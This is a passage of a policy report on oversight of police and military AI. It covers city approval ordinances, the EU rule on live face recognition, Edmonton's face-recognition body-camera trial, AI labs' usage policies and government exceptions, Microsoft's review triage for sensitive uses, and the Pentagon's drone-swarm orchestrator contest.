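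An ordinance needs to cover swaps, gifts and free trials as well as purchases, or police can use them to get around it. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Milwaukee police were considering trading 2.5 million jail booking photos to a software company for $24,000 worth of face-recognition licences. Narrow definitions cause a similar problem. Veritone's Track tool can identify people in video by features such as body size, so a ban on face recognition may not apply to it.

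Voters can also loosen the rules, as San Francisco's did in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. It lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before they bring a policy to the board. But drones also fall under a state law, AB 481, which overrides inconsistent city charters. In July 2024 the American Friends Service Committee accused the city's police of acquiring surveillance drones illegally. When a police customer says the city allows a purchase, a supplier should therefore check state law too.

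### The EU's rule on live face recognition

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in publicly accessible places, with a few exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them.

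The force first assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database. For each use, it then sends a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. The court or authority may approve the use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate, and the use must be limited in time, place and the people sought. The police must also notify the data protection and market surveillance authorities. They may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output.

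In a justified emergency, police can start before they have authorisation, as long as they request it within 24 hours. If someone abducts a child from a railway station on a Friday evening, for example, the police can load the child's photograph into the station's cameras at once and send their request to a judge by Saturday evening. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. A council could hardly work at that speed, but a judge who sees one urgent case at a time is badly placed to ask whether the city should own the system at all.

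The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An integrator that sells a face-matching drone only to an army, for example, is outside the Act. If it also sells the drone to the police, or the army lends one to the police for a summit, the Act covers the police use.

### The Edmonton trial

Police in Edmonton, in the Canadian province of Alberta, tested face recognition without a council vote or a judge's authorisation. Alberta had ordered all its police forces to adopt body cameras in 2023, as a transparency measure. In December 2025, up to 50 Edmonton officers began wearing cameras with face recognition from Axon, the dominant US supplier. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), the feature would run whenever a camera was actively recording, but in "Silent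 Mode", so that officers received no alerts. Trained officers would check possible matches later.

Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the cameras searched for 6,341 people whom police had flagged with labels such as "violent or assaultive" or "escape risk", and 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. If this had been live identification in the EU, searching for most of these people would probably have been unlawful, because an old flag for violence is not a specific and imminent threat. Searching for some of the 724 might have been lawful.

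The police service made the decision itself. Alberta's government told Global News that forces decide for themselves "whether and how to test or use new technologies" (*'Need to do things differently'*, 2026). The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, had reviewed the project in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said the commission had no objections because the project was only a proof of concept to collect data, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

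Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the Edmonton police's privacy assessment for their facial recognition trial on December 2, the day they announced the trial and one day before it started. McLeod said the police needed her approval before going ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her permission.

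The public saw little of the evidence behind the decision. Axon said its laboratory research showed the technology had become "significantly more accurate". It also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy, especially for darker-skinned people. Barry Friedman, a former chair of Axon's AI ethics board, called on the company to disclose its evaluations.

Axon had not made the face-recognition model and would not name the company that had. In April 2026, documents obtained by CBC News identified the company as Corsight AI, an Israeli firm. Corsight's systems have earned a mark from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment, but Essex Police in England temporarily paused their use of its model after another assessment indicated possible demographic bias. Edmonton residents could not have checked the model's record during the trial because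 they could not have known which model it was.

Axon (2025) argued that face recognition was already used in phones and airports, and that a limited field evaluation was the responsible next step. This argument has some merit, because laboratory tests can't fully reproduce short winter days and officers on the move. Nobody received an alert during the trial, so no officer could go after the wrong person on the spot because of a false match. But the software had to scan other people's faces to find anyone on the list. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, sees no legal basis for the trial, which Henderson disputes. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson calls it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she has observed in Canada.

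A "critical fault" stopped the trial's matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, though it is unclear whether they got them. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) noted that McLeod's review was still open in mid-April. At that point, the police still had to report to the commission before any further step, and the public had seen no count of correct and false matches.

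A silent test was a reasonable way to learn whether the cameras worked, but the approval is harder to defend. The commission approved the project with little scrutiny because it was only a test, and the regulator best placed to examine its effect on privacy received the paperwork too late to influence the design.

### How well public approval works

The main advantage of a public vote is that people can later check the reasons given for it against what happened. Santa Ana's police, for example, had to report that they used military equipment in 30 field incidents and at 11 community events between May 2024 and April 2025, whereas the Pentagon doesn't publish even the number of autonomous weapons it has reviewed. But KFI AM 640's *Santa Ana Police Admit Noncompliance with Military Equipment Law* (2025) noted that Santa Ana's report lacked specifics on injuries and complaints, which a council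 would need to judge whether the equipment did more good than harm.

Many forces don't publish that much. *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481* (Lindsay-Poland and Tu, 2026) checked the websites of all 58 California sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments, among others. Many agencies had not posted a use policy or annual report, or had removed earlier reports. Lindsay-Poland and Tu work for AFSC, which wants stricter controls, but anyone can repeat their check. The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the city's police failed to track grenades and tear gas effectively or to detail when, why and how officers used military equipment. AB 481 sets no fine for these failures. A council's main sanction is to refuse renewal, and it needs a decent report to decide when to refuse.

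Few councils have the staff to demand one. Los Angeles has a controller, and Sacramento has a city auditor, whose office produced a long *Audit of Sacramento Police Department's Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025). A town with a part-time council and one attorney will mostly rely on what the police and the manufacturer tell it. Campaigners provide some help. In October 2025 the ACLU of Northern California and the American Friends Service Committee published *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025), which gives councils and their lawyers guidance on reporting and public meetings. The guidance is useful, but it comes from groups that take a side in the debate.

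Software updates can add functions that even a diligent council has not reviewed. AB 481 defines a "type" of equipment by the manufacturer's model number, which may stay the same after an update that lets an approved drone follow a person automatically. The police still need fresh approval to use the drone for a new purpose or in a new manner, but a policy that authorises "surveillance" arguably covers automatic tracking already. A council can avoid this problem by listing the approved software functions in the policy.

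Police also have complaints about outside approval. Police associations opposed AB 481 in 2021, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety. Delay can do harm if the technology works. British police credit live face recognition with 1,300 arrests in two years, although that figure doesn't show how many of those people they would have caught anyway. Cory Dayley, a deputy chief in Calgary, told Global News that his force would welcome guidance from legislators but that the technology was already in use while the force waited.

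There seems to be no published count of how often councils refuse police requests, but councils do sometimes change what police propose. Santa Cruz's council told its police to add standard-issue assault rifles to the equipment under its policy, according to AFSC's *California Law Enforcement Agencies in Violation of State Law on Military Equipment*. San Francisco's board rejected one use of robots while approving the rest. A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because councils might be approving whatever they receive or police might be dropping requests they expect to lose. A useful study would compare the first drafts with the policies that councils passed, since AB 481 requires police to post both.

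## Which military customers and uses the AI labs say they accept

When an AI lab agrees to supply an army, outsiders can usually read only the lab's general rules, which consist of a usage policy and perhaps a page about exceptions or a statement of principles. Armed forces usually negotiate contractual exceptions to those rules. If the rules ban weapons work, a drone start-up buying ordinary access can't use the model, but outsiders can't tell from the ban what the lab has agreed with the Pentagon. By contrast, when a city council votes on police equipment, residents can read the policy it adopts.

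The rules still matter because negotiations start from them and they show which uses need an exception. They also change often. New versions of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules took effect in November 2026.

### What the rules forbid on weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed ban. Its *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy bars customers from designing, producing or testing weapons, developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or mounting weapons on drones.

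An integrator that adds an explosive charge to the vehicle-spotting drone breaks this policy whether an operator or the model picks the truck, because the policy doesn't distinguish between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons as the Pentagon does. Following an enemy's trucks with the unarmed drone probably breaks it too, because the policy bans tracking "a person or their property" without consent and gives battlefield management as an example.

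The policy also has safety rules for machines that Claude controls. If Claude steers a drone where people may be present, and nobody approves its commands first, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it. The drone must also stop or stay in a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic. This second rule is sensible for a delivery drone, but armies want autonomy largely so that drones can keep operating when jamming cuts the connection.

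OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. A separate line bans use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Read literally, this line requires approval even for an officer who only wants to translate captured documents.

xAI, the maker of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI (2026) bans the development of biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, but has no clause on conventional weapons or military customers. It does forbid users to "critically harm" human life or destroy property, which would rule out an armed drone if the company applied it to armies. It seems not to. According to Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, xAI accepted an "all lawful use" standard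 that opens Grok to weapons development and intelligence analysis.

The French lab Mistral bans military content for users of its chatbot, but the ban does not cover the deployments it provides to the French armed forces. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", but it exempts open-weight models and any product that runs on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. France's armed forces ministry has a three-year contract for on-premises and private deployments, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026). Mistral AI (2026) has separate terms for customers who run the models themselves, which allow Mistral one audit a year and set no limit on military use. Mistral issued a newer version of the general policy in June 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so the current wording may differ.

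Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military, warfare and espionage uses, but since 2024 Meta has let a growing list of governments use Llama for national security. Meta also can't see most of the use it forbids, because Llama is an open-weight model. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that in July Meta replaced the terms of its Llama service with broader ones for "Meta Models". The Llama rules may not apply to Meta's newer Muse models.

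Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) mostly addresses the general public. It bans help with terrorism, self-harm and illegal activity, but these bans give little guidance on weapons that an army may lawfully use. Microsoft requires every customer of its AI services to follow a code of conduct in addition to its general product terms. It has made no general pledge against military work.

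### Surveillance and police work

Anthropic's policy bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom police investigate, arrest or charge. It also bans using Claude for face recognition or predictive policing, or to improve other surveillance tools for those purposes. Police can still use Claude for legal research. When Anthropic reworded these rules in August 2025, it said it continued to support "appropriate back-office and analytical use".

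Under OpenAI's policy, customers may "never" use its services for face-recognition databases without consent or for live biometric identification in public places. The ban on live identification is stricter than the EU's rule, which has exceptions for police. But "never" may not be final, because the policy lets OpenAI grant exceptions to "certain restrictions" without listing them. The Edmonton body-camera trial would probably have broken both companies' rules if it had used their models.

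Microsoft's best-known limit also concerns police. In 2024, as Quartz reported, it banned face recognition "by or for" US police departments on its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It also barred police worldwide from using the service for live face recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft has since merged several product codes into one, so a police supplier would need to check the merged code, as the 2024 reports may be out of date. Google forbids using other people's biometrics without "legally-required consent", in the words of ConductAtlas, but a police force with statutory powers may not need consent.

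The promises are narrower for governments with a negotiated contract, and mostly concern domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships, published in July 2026, rule out mass domestic surveillance, defined as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring of people within a government's own jurisdiction. They also rule out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them. That definition of surveillance arguably allows a bulk monitoring programme that a legislature has authorised with some limits. OpenAI would probably answer that elected legislatures should settle such questions, but that answer is weaker if the legislature wrote the law before AI could read everyone's messages.

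### Which countries and owners the labs exclude

Anthropic forbids customers to give anyone access to Claude in violation of its list of supported regions. A company could get around the list by setting up a subsidiary in a permitted country, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the rule to any company more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, wherever it operates. An integrator with foreign investors therefore needs to check its ownership before it builds Claude into a product.

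SpaceXSI forbids customers to break US export law or to offer its service in regions where SpaceXSI doesn't. Meta lists who benefits from its Llama exceptions: the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, then France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU institutions, according to Briefly's *Meta Allows US Allies to Access Llama AI Models for Military Training*. The list has limited force because Llama is an open-weight model, so a government that isn't on the list can download it and ignore the licence.

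OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, but its principles contain no list of approved countries and say that alliance alone "is not enough". The company also weighs democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular deployment. For some US partners that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", it considers strategic alignment, but that alone does not settle the decision. Under this test, OpenAI could refuse an ally or accept an autocracy, and reviewers acting in good faith could easily disagree about the same country.

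The main rules, before any contract changes them, are as follows.

| Lab | Weapons | Surveillance and police | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Bans designing, making or operating them, including targeting software and armed drones | Bans tracking without consent, face recognition and decisions on whom to arrest | By contract, "in Anthropic's judgment" |
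| OpenAI (November 2026) | Bans developing, buying or using them | Bans live biometric identification in public; other police uses need approval | Case by case, after OpenAI's review |
| Google (December 2024) | Bans help with terrorism and illegal activity; the pledge against weapons work ended in 2025 | Bans using biometrics without legally required consent | At Google's discretion, for example for substantial public benefit |
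| Microsoft | No general pledge against military work | Banned face recognition for US police on Azure OpenAI in 2024 | Individual contracts |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans military and warfare uses | Bans espionage | Named allied governments and their suppliers |
| SpaceXSI, formerly xAI (August 2026) | Bans weapons of mass destruction | Bans espionage and stalking | No clause in the policy, but a Pentagon deal for "all lawful use" |
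| Mistral (November 2025) | Bans military content on its own platform | Bans content that violates privacy | None needed if the customer runs the model |

### Anthropic's government exceptions

A lawsuit has made the exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy unusually visible. The policy sets a general ban but lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic must judge that the contract's limits and the safeguards are together adequate to mitigate the potential harms.

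According to Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, the company considers whether the model suits the proposed use, what the law lets the agency do, and what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes. It also considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, and how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic. That willingness matters because a lab that can't see a classified customer's work has few other ways to learn about it.

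Anthropic's first exceptions, made in 2024, were narrow. They allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy. All other restrictions still applied, including those on weapons and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a rating in its safety policy for less dangerous models.

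In October 2025 Axios' *Scoop* reported, from one unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to go further and let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with a person in the loop. They would also be able to get recommendations as well as analysis on foreign intelligence, generate war games and training material, and try out possible future uses in an isolated test environment.

By January 2026, Anthropic's special policy for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The companies whose platforms gave the Pentagon access to Claude had agreed to this policy, so it bound them too. When the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions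 but kept two that had been in the policy from the start, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued mainly that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. It also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

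Anthropic's public policy bans all work on armed drones, but the terms it offered the Pentagon would apparently have allowed Claude in an armed drone whose operator picks each target. Those terms would have exempted the Pentagon from almost the whole rule. That isn't necessarily wrong, since the Pentagon has lawyers, testers and a chain of command that an anonymous account holder lacks. But the public policy is not evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to sell Claude for weapons work.

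In December 2025, Anthropic's help page still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception, and stated that the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations remained. The page may have been out of date, or Anthropic may not count an operation as "malicious" if a government has lawfully ordered it. Either way, a legislator or employee who relied on the page would have badly underestimated what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

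### OpenAI's approval process

OpenAI's usage policy requires approval for every national security use, even harmless ones. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An approval covers only that partner and that use, under the agreed conditions. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy, under which restrictions may be tailored to a whole agency.

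The July principles explain what OpenAI will approve, which is more than the weapons ban might suggest. They don't exclude offensive military operations or "categorically" disallow targeting. OpenAI opposes systems that select and engage targets without appropriate human authorisation, but adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the time, the area and other constraints.

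This is close to the Pentagon's approach in Directive 3000.09. A drone that hunts trucks of a certain make over one valley for one hour might qualify, though OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to ask what role the system plays in targeting, how close it comes to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it.

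OpenAI's Pentagon contract sets a firmer limit than its principles do. In a letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described the limit as "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The truck-hunting drone is an autonomous weapon under US policy, so the contract seems to forbid what the principles might allow. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the contract's restrictions consistent with the principles, which they can be because a contract may always be stricter. OpenAI could agree to looser terms with its next customer without changing the principles.

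OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which past decisions build up into "case law" and make the rules clearer. Case law works largely because courts publish their decisions, so later parties can rely on them and critics can find inconsistencies. OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow. Staff might be able to hold managers to an earlier decision, but an integrator planning a product won't know it exists.

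### How the earlier bans ended

Most of the labs' military business is recent. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse intelligence. Google withdrew, and the data company Palantir took over the work, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. The same year Google published AI principles with four "applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights. It removed the whole list in February 2025, according to AllSides' *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). By April 2026 more than 560 employees had written to Google asking it to refuse classified military work, but Google agreed to do the work.

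OpenAI's policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024, when the company deleted those words. In its public changelog, OpenAI described that day's revision as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and did not mention that it had opened itself to military customers. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Anduril (2024) promised that "technically-informed protocols" would guide the work but gave no details of them.

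Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama but made exceptions. In November 2024 it offered Llama to US agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Oracle, though TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* pointed out that the policy still prohibited military use. In one of Meta's more modest examples, Oracle used Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. The policy for Llama 4 repeated the ban, so a contractor reading only the licence would conclude that it prohibits the military uses Meta has publicly invited.

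The labs defend this shift by arguing that democracies shouldn't go without tools that their adversaries will have. Critics say the companies are motivated by money. Both reasons may well have played a part, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered. A lab can change its published policy before a drone programme reaches its first test, so an integrator that relies on the policy should keep a dated copy and get the permissions it needs into its contract.

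### Who decides, and what outsiders can learn

The current rules of Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and SpaceXSI don't name a person or committee that decides on military customers. Anthropic refers to its own judgment, and OpenAI to "a set process". OpenAI (2024) was more specific, describing a formal review led by its Product Policy and National Security teams. OpenAI has since said that David Kris, a national security expert, helped draft the 2026 principles, but it hasn't said who applies them. Google may make exceptions at its own discretion. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for government agencies unsure whether their use of Llama is permitted. Microsoft has described an Office of Responsible AI that reviews sensitive uses.

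The labs also differ in how fully they publish their criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detail, but neither explains how it weighs one factor against another, or whether a very bad answer on oversight can be enough to reject a request that does well on everything else. Google's main test, whether substantial public benefit outweighs harm, could justify almost any decision. Mistral and SpaceXSI publish no criteria for choosing military customers.

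None of the seven labs seems to publish how many military customers it has turned away, or a list of the exceptions in force. Labs disclosed little about enforcement even before they had much military business. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers examined by Stanford researchers in 2023 published their prohibited uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

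The labs have good reasons to say little about the military work they accept or refuse. A company with a classified contract can't describe the missions, and even disclosing a refusal might reveal what an intelligence agency was trying to do. Labs also have a commercial reason, because if they disclose a concession to one customer, the next will start by demanding the same. US labs can now lose contracts under NSPM-11 for a "pattern of conduct", and a published list of refusals would be easy to use as evidence of one.

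Human rights groups are not satisfied. Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on May 5, 2026 to ask about the risks of military use. OpenAI replied within a week, restating its red lines and promising technical guardrails and embedded staff, but it did not say who approves customers. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) was published. In June a coalition called on companies to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain" in Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). The coalition also asked governments to disclose how they use AI in combat, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

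One can support disclosure without supporting the coalition's larger demand. A lab can keep missions secret and still publish the categories of use it permits. Anthropic did so voluntarily in 2024, and the court did the same in its 2026 order by mentioning offensive cyber operations without describing any. Secrecy about missions is also a weak excuse for not naming the executive or committee that decides. A lab could also publish how many requests it approved, changed and refused. When a lab has only a handful of military customers, a yearly count might identify one of them, but the lab could combine several years or report police and military requests together.

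Mistral promises less than labs that limit how customers use their models. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence customers* (2026). Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of the company's revenue. It has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, and its smaller models could go into drones. Mensch questions whether a software company has the standing to tell soldiers what they may do. His position is plainly not a safeguard, but he accepts that Mistral is responsible for choosing whom it works with. That decision matters more at Mistral than at a lab with limits on use, because Mistral leaves every later choice to the customer.

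## Sorting requests for review

Most requests for an AI model or device first reach a company's sales team, which has to notice which ones need review. The team can accept some requests itself, send others to specialists and pass a few to top management. If it treats a dangerous request as routine, the request will never reach anyone with the knowledge or authority to refuse it.

Such mistakes are hard to correct once a model is on a military network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in operations, but other labs have little more visibility or control on a classified network.

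### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft publishes an unusually detailed account of how it sorts requests, through a programme called Sensitive Uses. Under the rules in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), teams report a system for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets priority for health care
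- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights, for example through computer vision in public places that could limit freedom of assembly

The word "misuse" makes these triggers much wider. Even if a police force wants a camera system only to find lost children, the team has to report the request if the force could foreseeably use the system to identify protesters. A salesperson can't clear the request just by accepting the customer's stated purpose.

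The reports come from teams that develop products or build custom systems for customers. These teams know their projects well but also want to deliver them, so a team unsure whether a trigger applies has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Microsoft has reduced the need for such judgments in a larger process for generative AI releases. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a few fact-based questions, and the system automatically sends them the requirements that fit their project. Microsoft has also added quality checks on the sorting. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 cases through this process.

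A company that sells to armies could copy this method. Sales staff will disagree about whether a use is "high-risk", but they can usually find out who the final user is, whether the system will connect to a weapon, and whether its output will affect what happens to a particular person. If they don't know any one of these, the request should go to specialists. Someone should also recheck a sample of the requests the sales team accepted, since otherwise nobody will discover what the team missed.

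Besides relying on its own teams' reports, Microsoft requires additional review for some sensitive uses before a customer can get access to a capability, according to its responsible AI page as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026). This is safer for a product like face recognition, because a careless salesperson can't enable it for a customer without that review.

The review team's backgrounds include engineering, cybersecurity, law, social science and international relations. A Sensitive Uses Panel adds people from elsewhere in the company who know about human rights, privacy and security. Reviews end in requirements that often go beyond Microsoft's general rules. For example, the product team for a tool that drafts part of a radiology report left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve the text before it entered a patient's record. Microsoft says it has also declined to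 build or deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

The team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, almost a quarter, arrived in the year to June 2026. Over 30 percent of that year's cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30 percent were custom systems for customers. Of the custom systems, about 21 percent were for healthcare and life sciences and 10 percent for financial services. Microsoft gives no share for defence or police work. The figures count submissions, so they don't show how many projects Microsoft refused.

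A defence company would also need to refine Microsoft's triggers. Almost every part of a weapon could contribute to physical injury, so an integrator that makes only armed drones would send all its work to the same reviewers. It needs a further test to separate requests that specialists can settle from those that top management should decide.

### What to review

The sorting also depends on what the company reviews, which can be the customer, the contract, the use or the component it would supply.

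| Object of review | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | One check can cover many sales, and much of the evidence is public | An acceptable army may ask for an unacceptable use |
| Contract | Every sale has one, so the company can block signature until the review ends | It may allow hundreds of uses, or name only a partner |
| Use | It is closest to the possible harm | The supplier relies on the customer's description, which may be vague or soon out of date |
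| Component | The supplier's engineers understand it and can test it | It can look harmless apart from the finished system |

The contract stage is the best time to stop a sale, but reviewers should mostly ask how the customer will use the product. Amendments and renewals need the same check as new contracts, because a customer can add a weapons project to an agreement that began with office software.

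When a lab sells through partners, the final user is harder to identify. Suppose a lab sells model access to a software firm whose order form mentions "fleet management". The firm supplies an integrator, which supplies an army. The lab's sales team sees an ordinary business customer and may quickly accept the order. To prevent this, the lab can require partners to name the final user and the finished product before it signs a contract. Some partners won't be allowed to share this information because the programme is classified. The lab then has to find someone with a security clearance to ask, or decide whether to sell without knowing.

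The component problem can arise even when everyone is open about the customer. An armed drone might contain separate software for understanding speech, planning routes, steadying the camera and recognising vehicles, all of which has civilian uses. If a different team reviews each part, every team may approve its part without anyone having considered the weapon.

Reviewers can avoid this by starting with the most dangerous thing the finished system will do, then asking whether an error in the component could change what the system attacks, or when. A battery supplier can normally answer no, and its request can go back to the sales team, but the supplier of the vehicle recognition clearly can't. This rule will delay some harmless sales, and a customer who dislikes the delay may turn to an open-weight model. But without a rule like this, a company can help build a weapon by accident.

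Microsoft's revised internal standard deals with part of this problem. It sets core requirements for models, developer platforms and finished applications. Additional requirements for particular scenarios, such as AI agents, apply to all three. A defence supplier could likewise treat "part of a weapon" as a scenario.

### Five requests

Suppose an AI lab has accepted a government as a customer and receives five requests from it. The lab could reasonably let its sales team accept uses that the published policy allows and whose errors are easy to correct. Specialists would handle requests that depend on technical or legal facts. Top management would decide on anything that helps direct lethal force or needs an exception to a published ban.

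The sales team can handle a request for a **logistics chatbot** that tells supply clerks where to find spare parts, because a wrong answer would probably just send a clerk to the wrong shelf. But if the army is buying general access to the underlying model and mentions spare parts only as an example, the request covers far more than logistics and needs specialist review. Under OpenAI's usage policy, even the chatbot would need approval.

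**Satellite image analysis** should go to specialists, since the same software can count flooded houses or parked tanks. The specialists need to know who will receive the results and how quickly. A monthly report on harbour construction is unlikely to be used to direct an attack, but coordinates that reach an artillery unit within minutes could be, so top management should review requests of that kind. The specialists should ask for a diagram of the systems that will receive the output, because the phrase "situational awareness" could describe either use.

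**Voice commands for drones** should go to the most senior approvers if the drones are armed or the customer plans to arm them, even though the feature sounds like an office dictation tool. For unarmed survey drones, specialists can approve it after testing how the system handles noise and misheard words. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quotes an order that the Pentagon wants drones to follow: hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't define a threat or say what the drones should do about one. Some part of the software has to fill those gaps, and if the language model does this, it is doing more than translating the order.

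**Target recognition on a munition** always goes to top management, after specialists have prepared the evidence. The model helps determine what the weapon hits, and it will probably run on the munition, where the lab can't correct it. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban such work in their usage policies unless they grant an exception. If management has already decided never to grant one, the sales team can refuse the same day and spare the customer a long review that would end in refusal anyway. The team should still record the refusal, so that management learns how often customers make such requests.

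A sales team trained to look for weapons might miss **face matching at a border**. It meets at least two of Microsoft's triggers, because a false match can affect whether someone may enter a country and the system can restrict people's rights. Specialists could approve a gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photograph, provided an officer checks the failures. Top management should decide on any request to search everyone in the arrivals hall against a watchlist, even if the model is the same, because the government decides who is on the list and each extra face is another chance of a false match.

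### The drone swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon put a version of the voice-command request to the whole industry. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards. The unit ran it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a drone organisation under Special Operations Command. They wanted an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a fleet of drones. Each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, Breaking Defense reported, but an orchestrator might let one service member without special training direct a whole group.

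The contest had five phases, beginning with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a republished Bloomberg story, reports that later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination". A company that entered to provide the speech software would be helping a programme that was meant to end in attacks.

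The contest's purpose and rules are public, but most of what outsiders know about the labs comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which relies on documents and unnamed people.

Google's proposal was among those selected, but the company told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The evidence about Google's reasons is somewhat better because Bloomberg saw records. They showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and that several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

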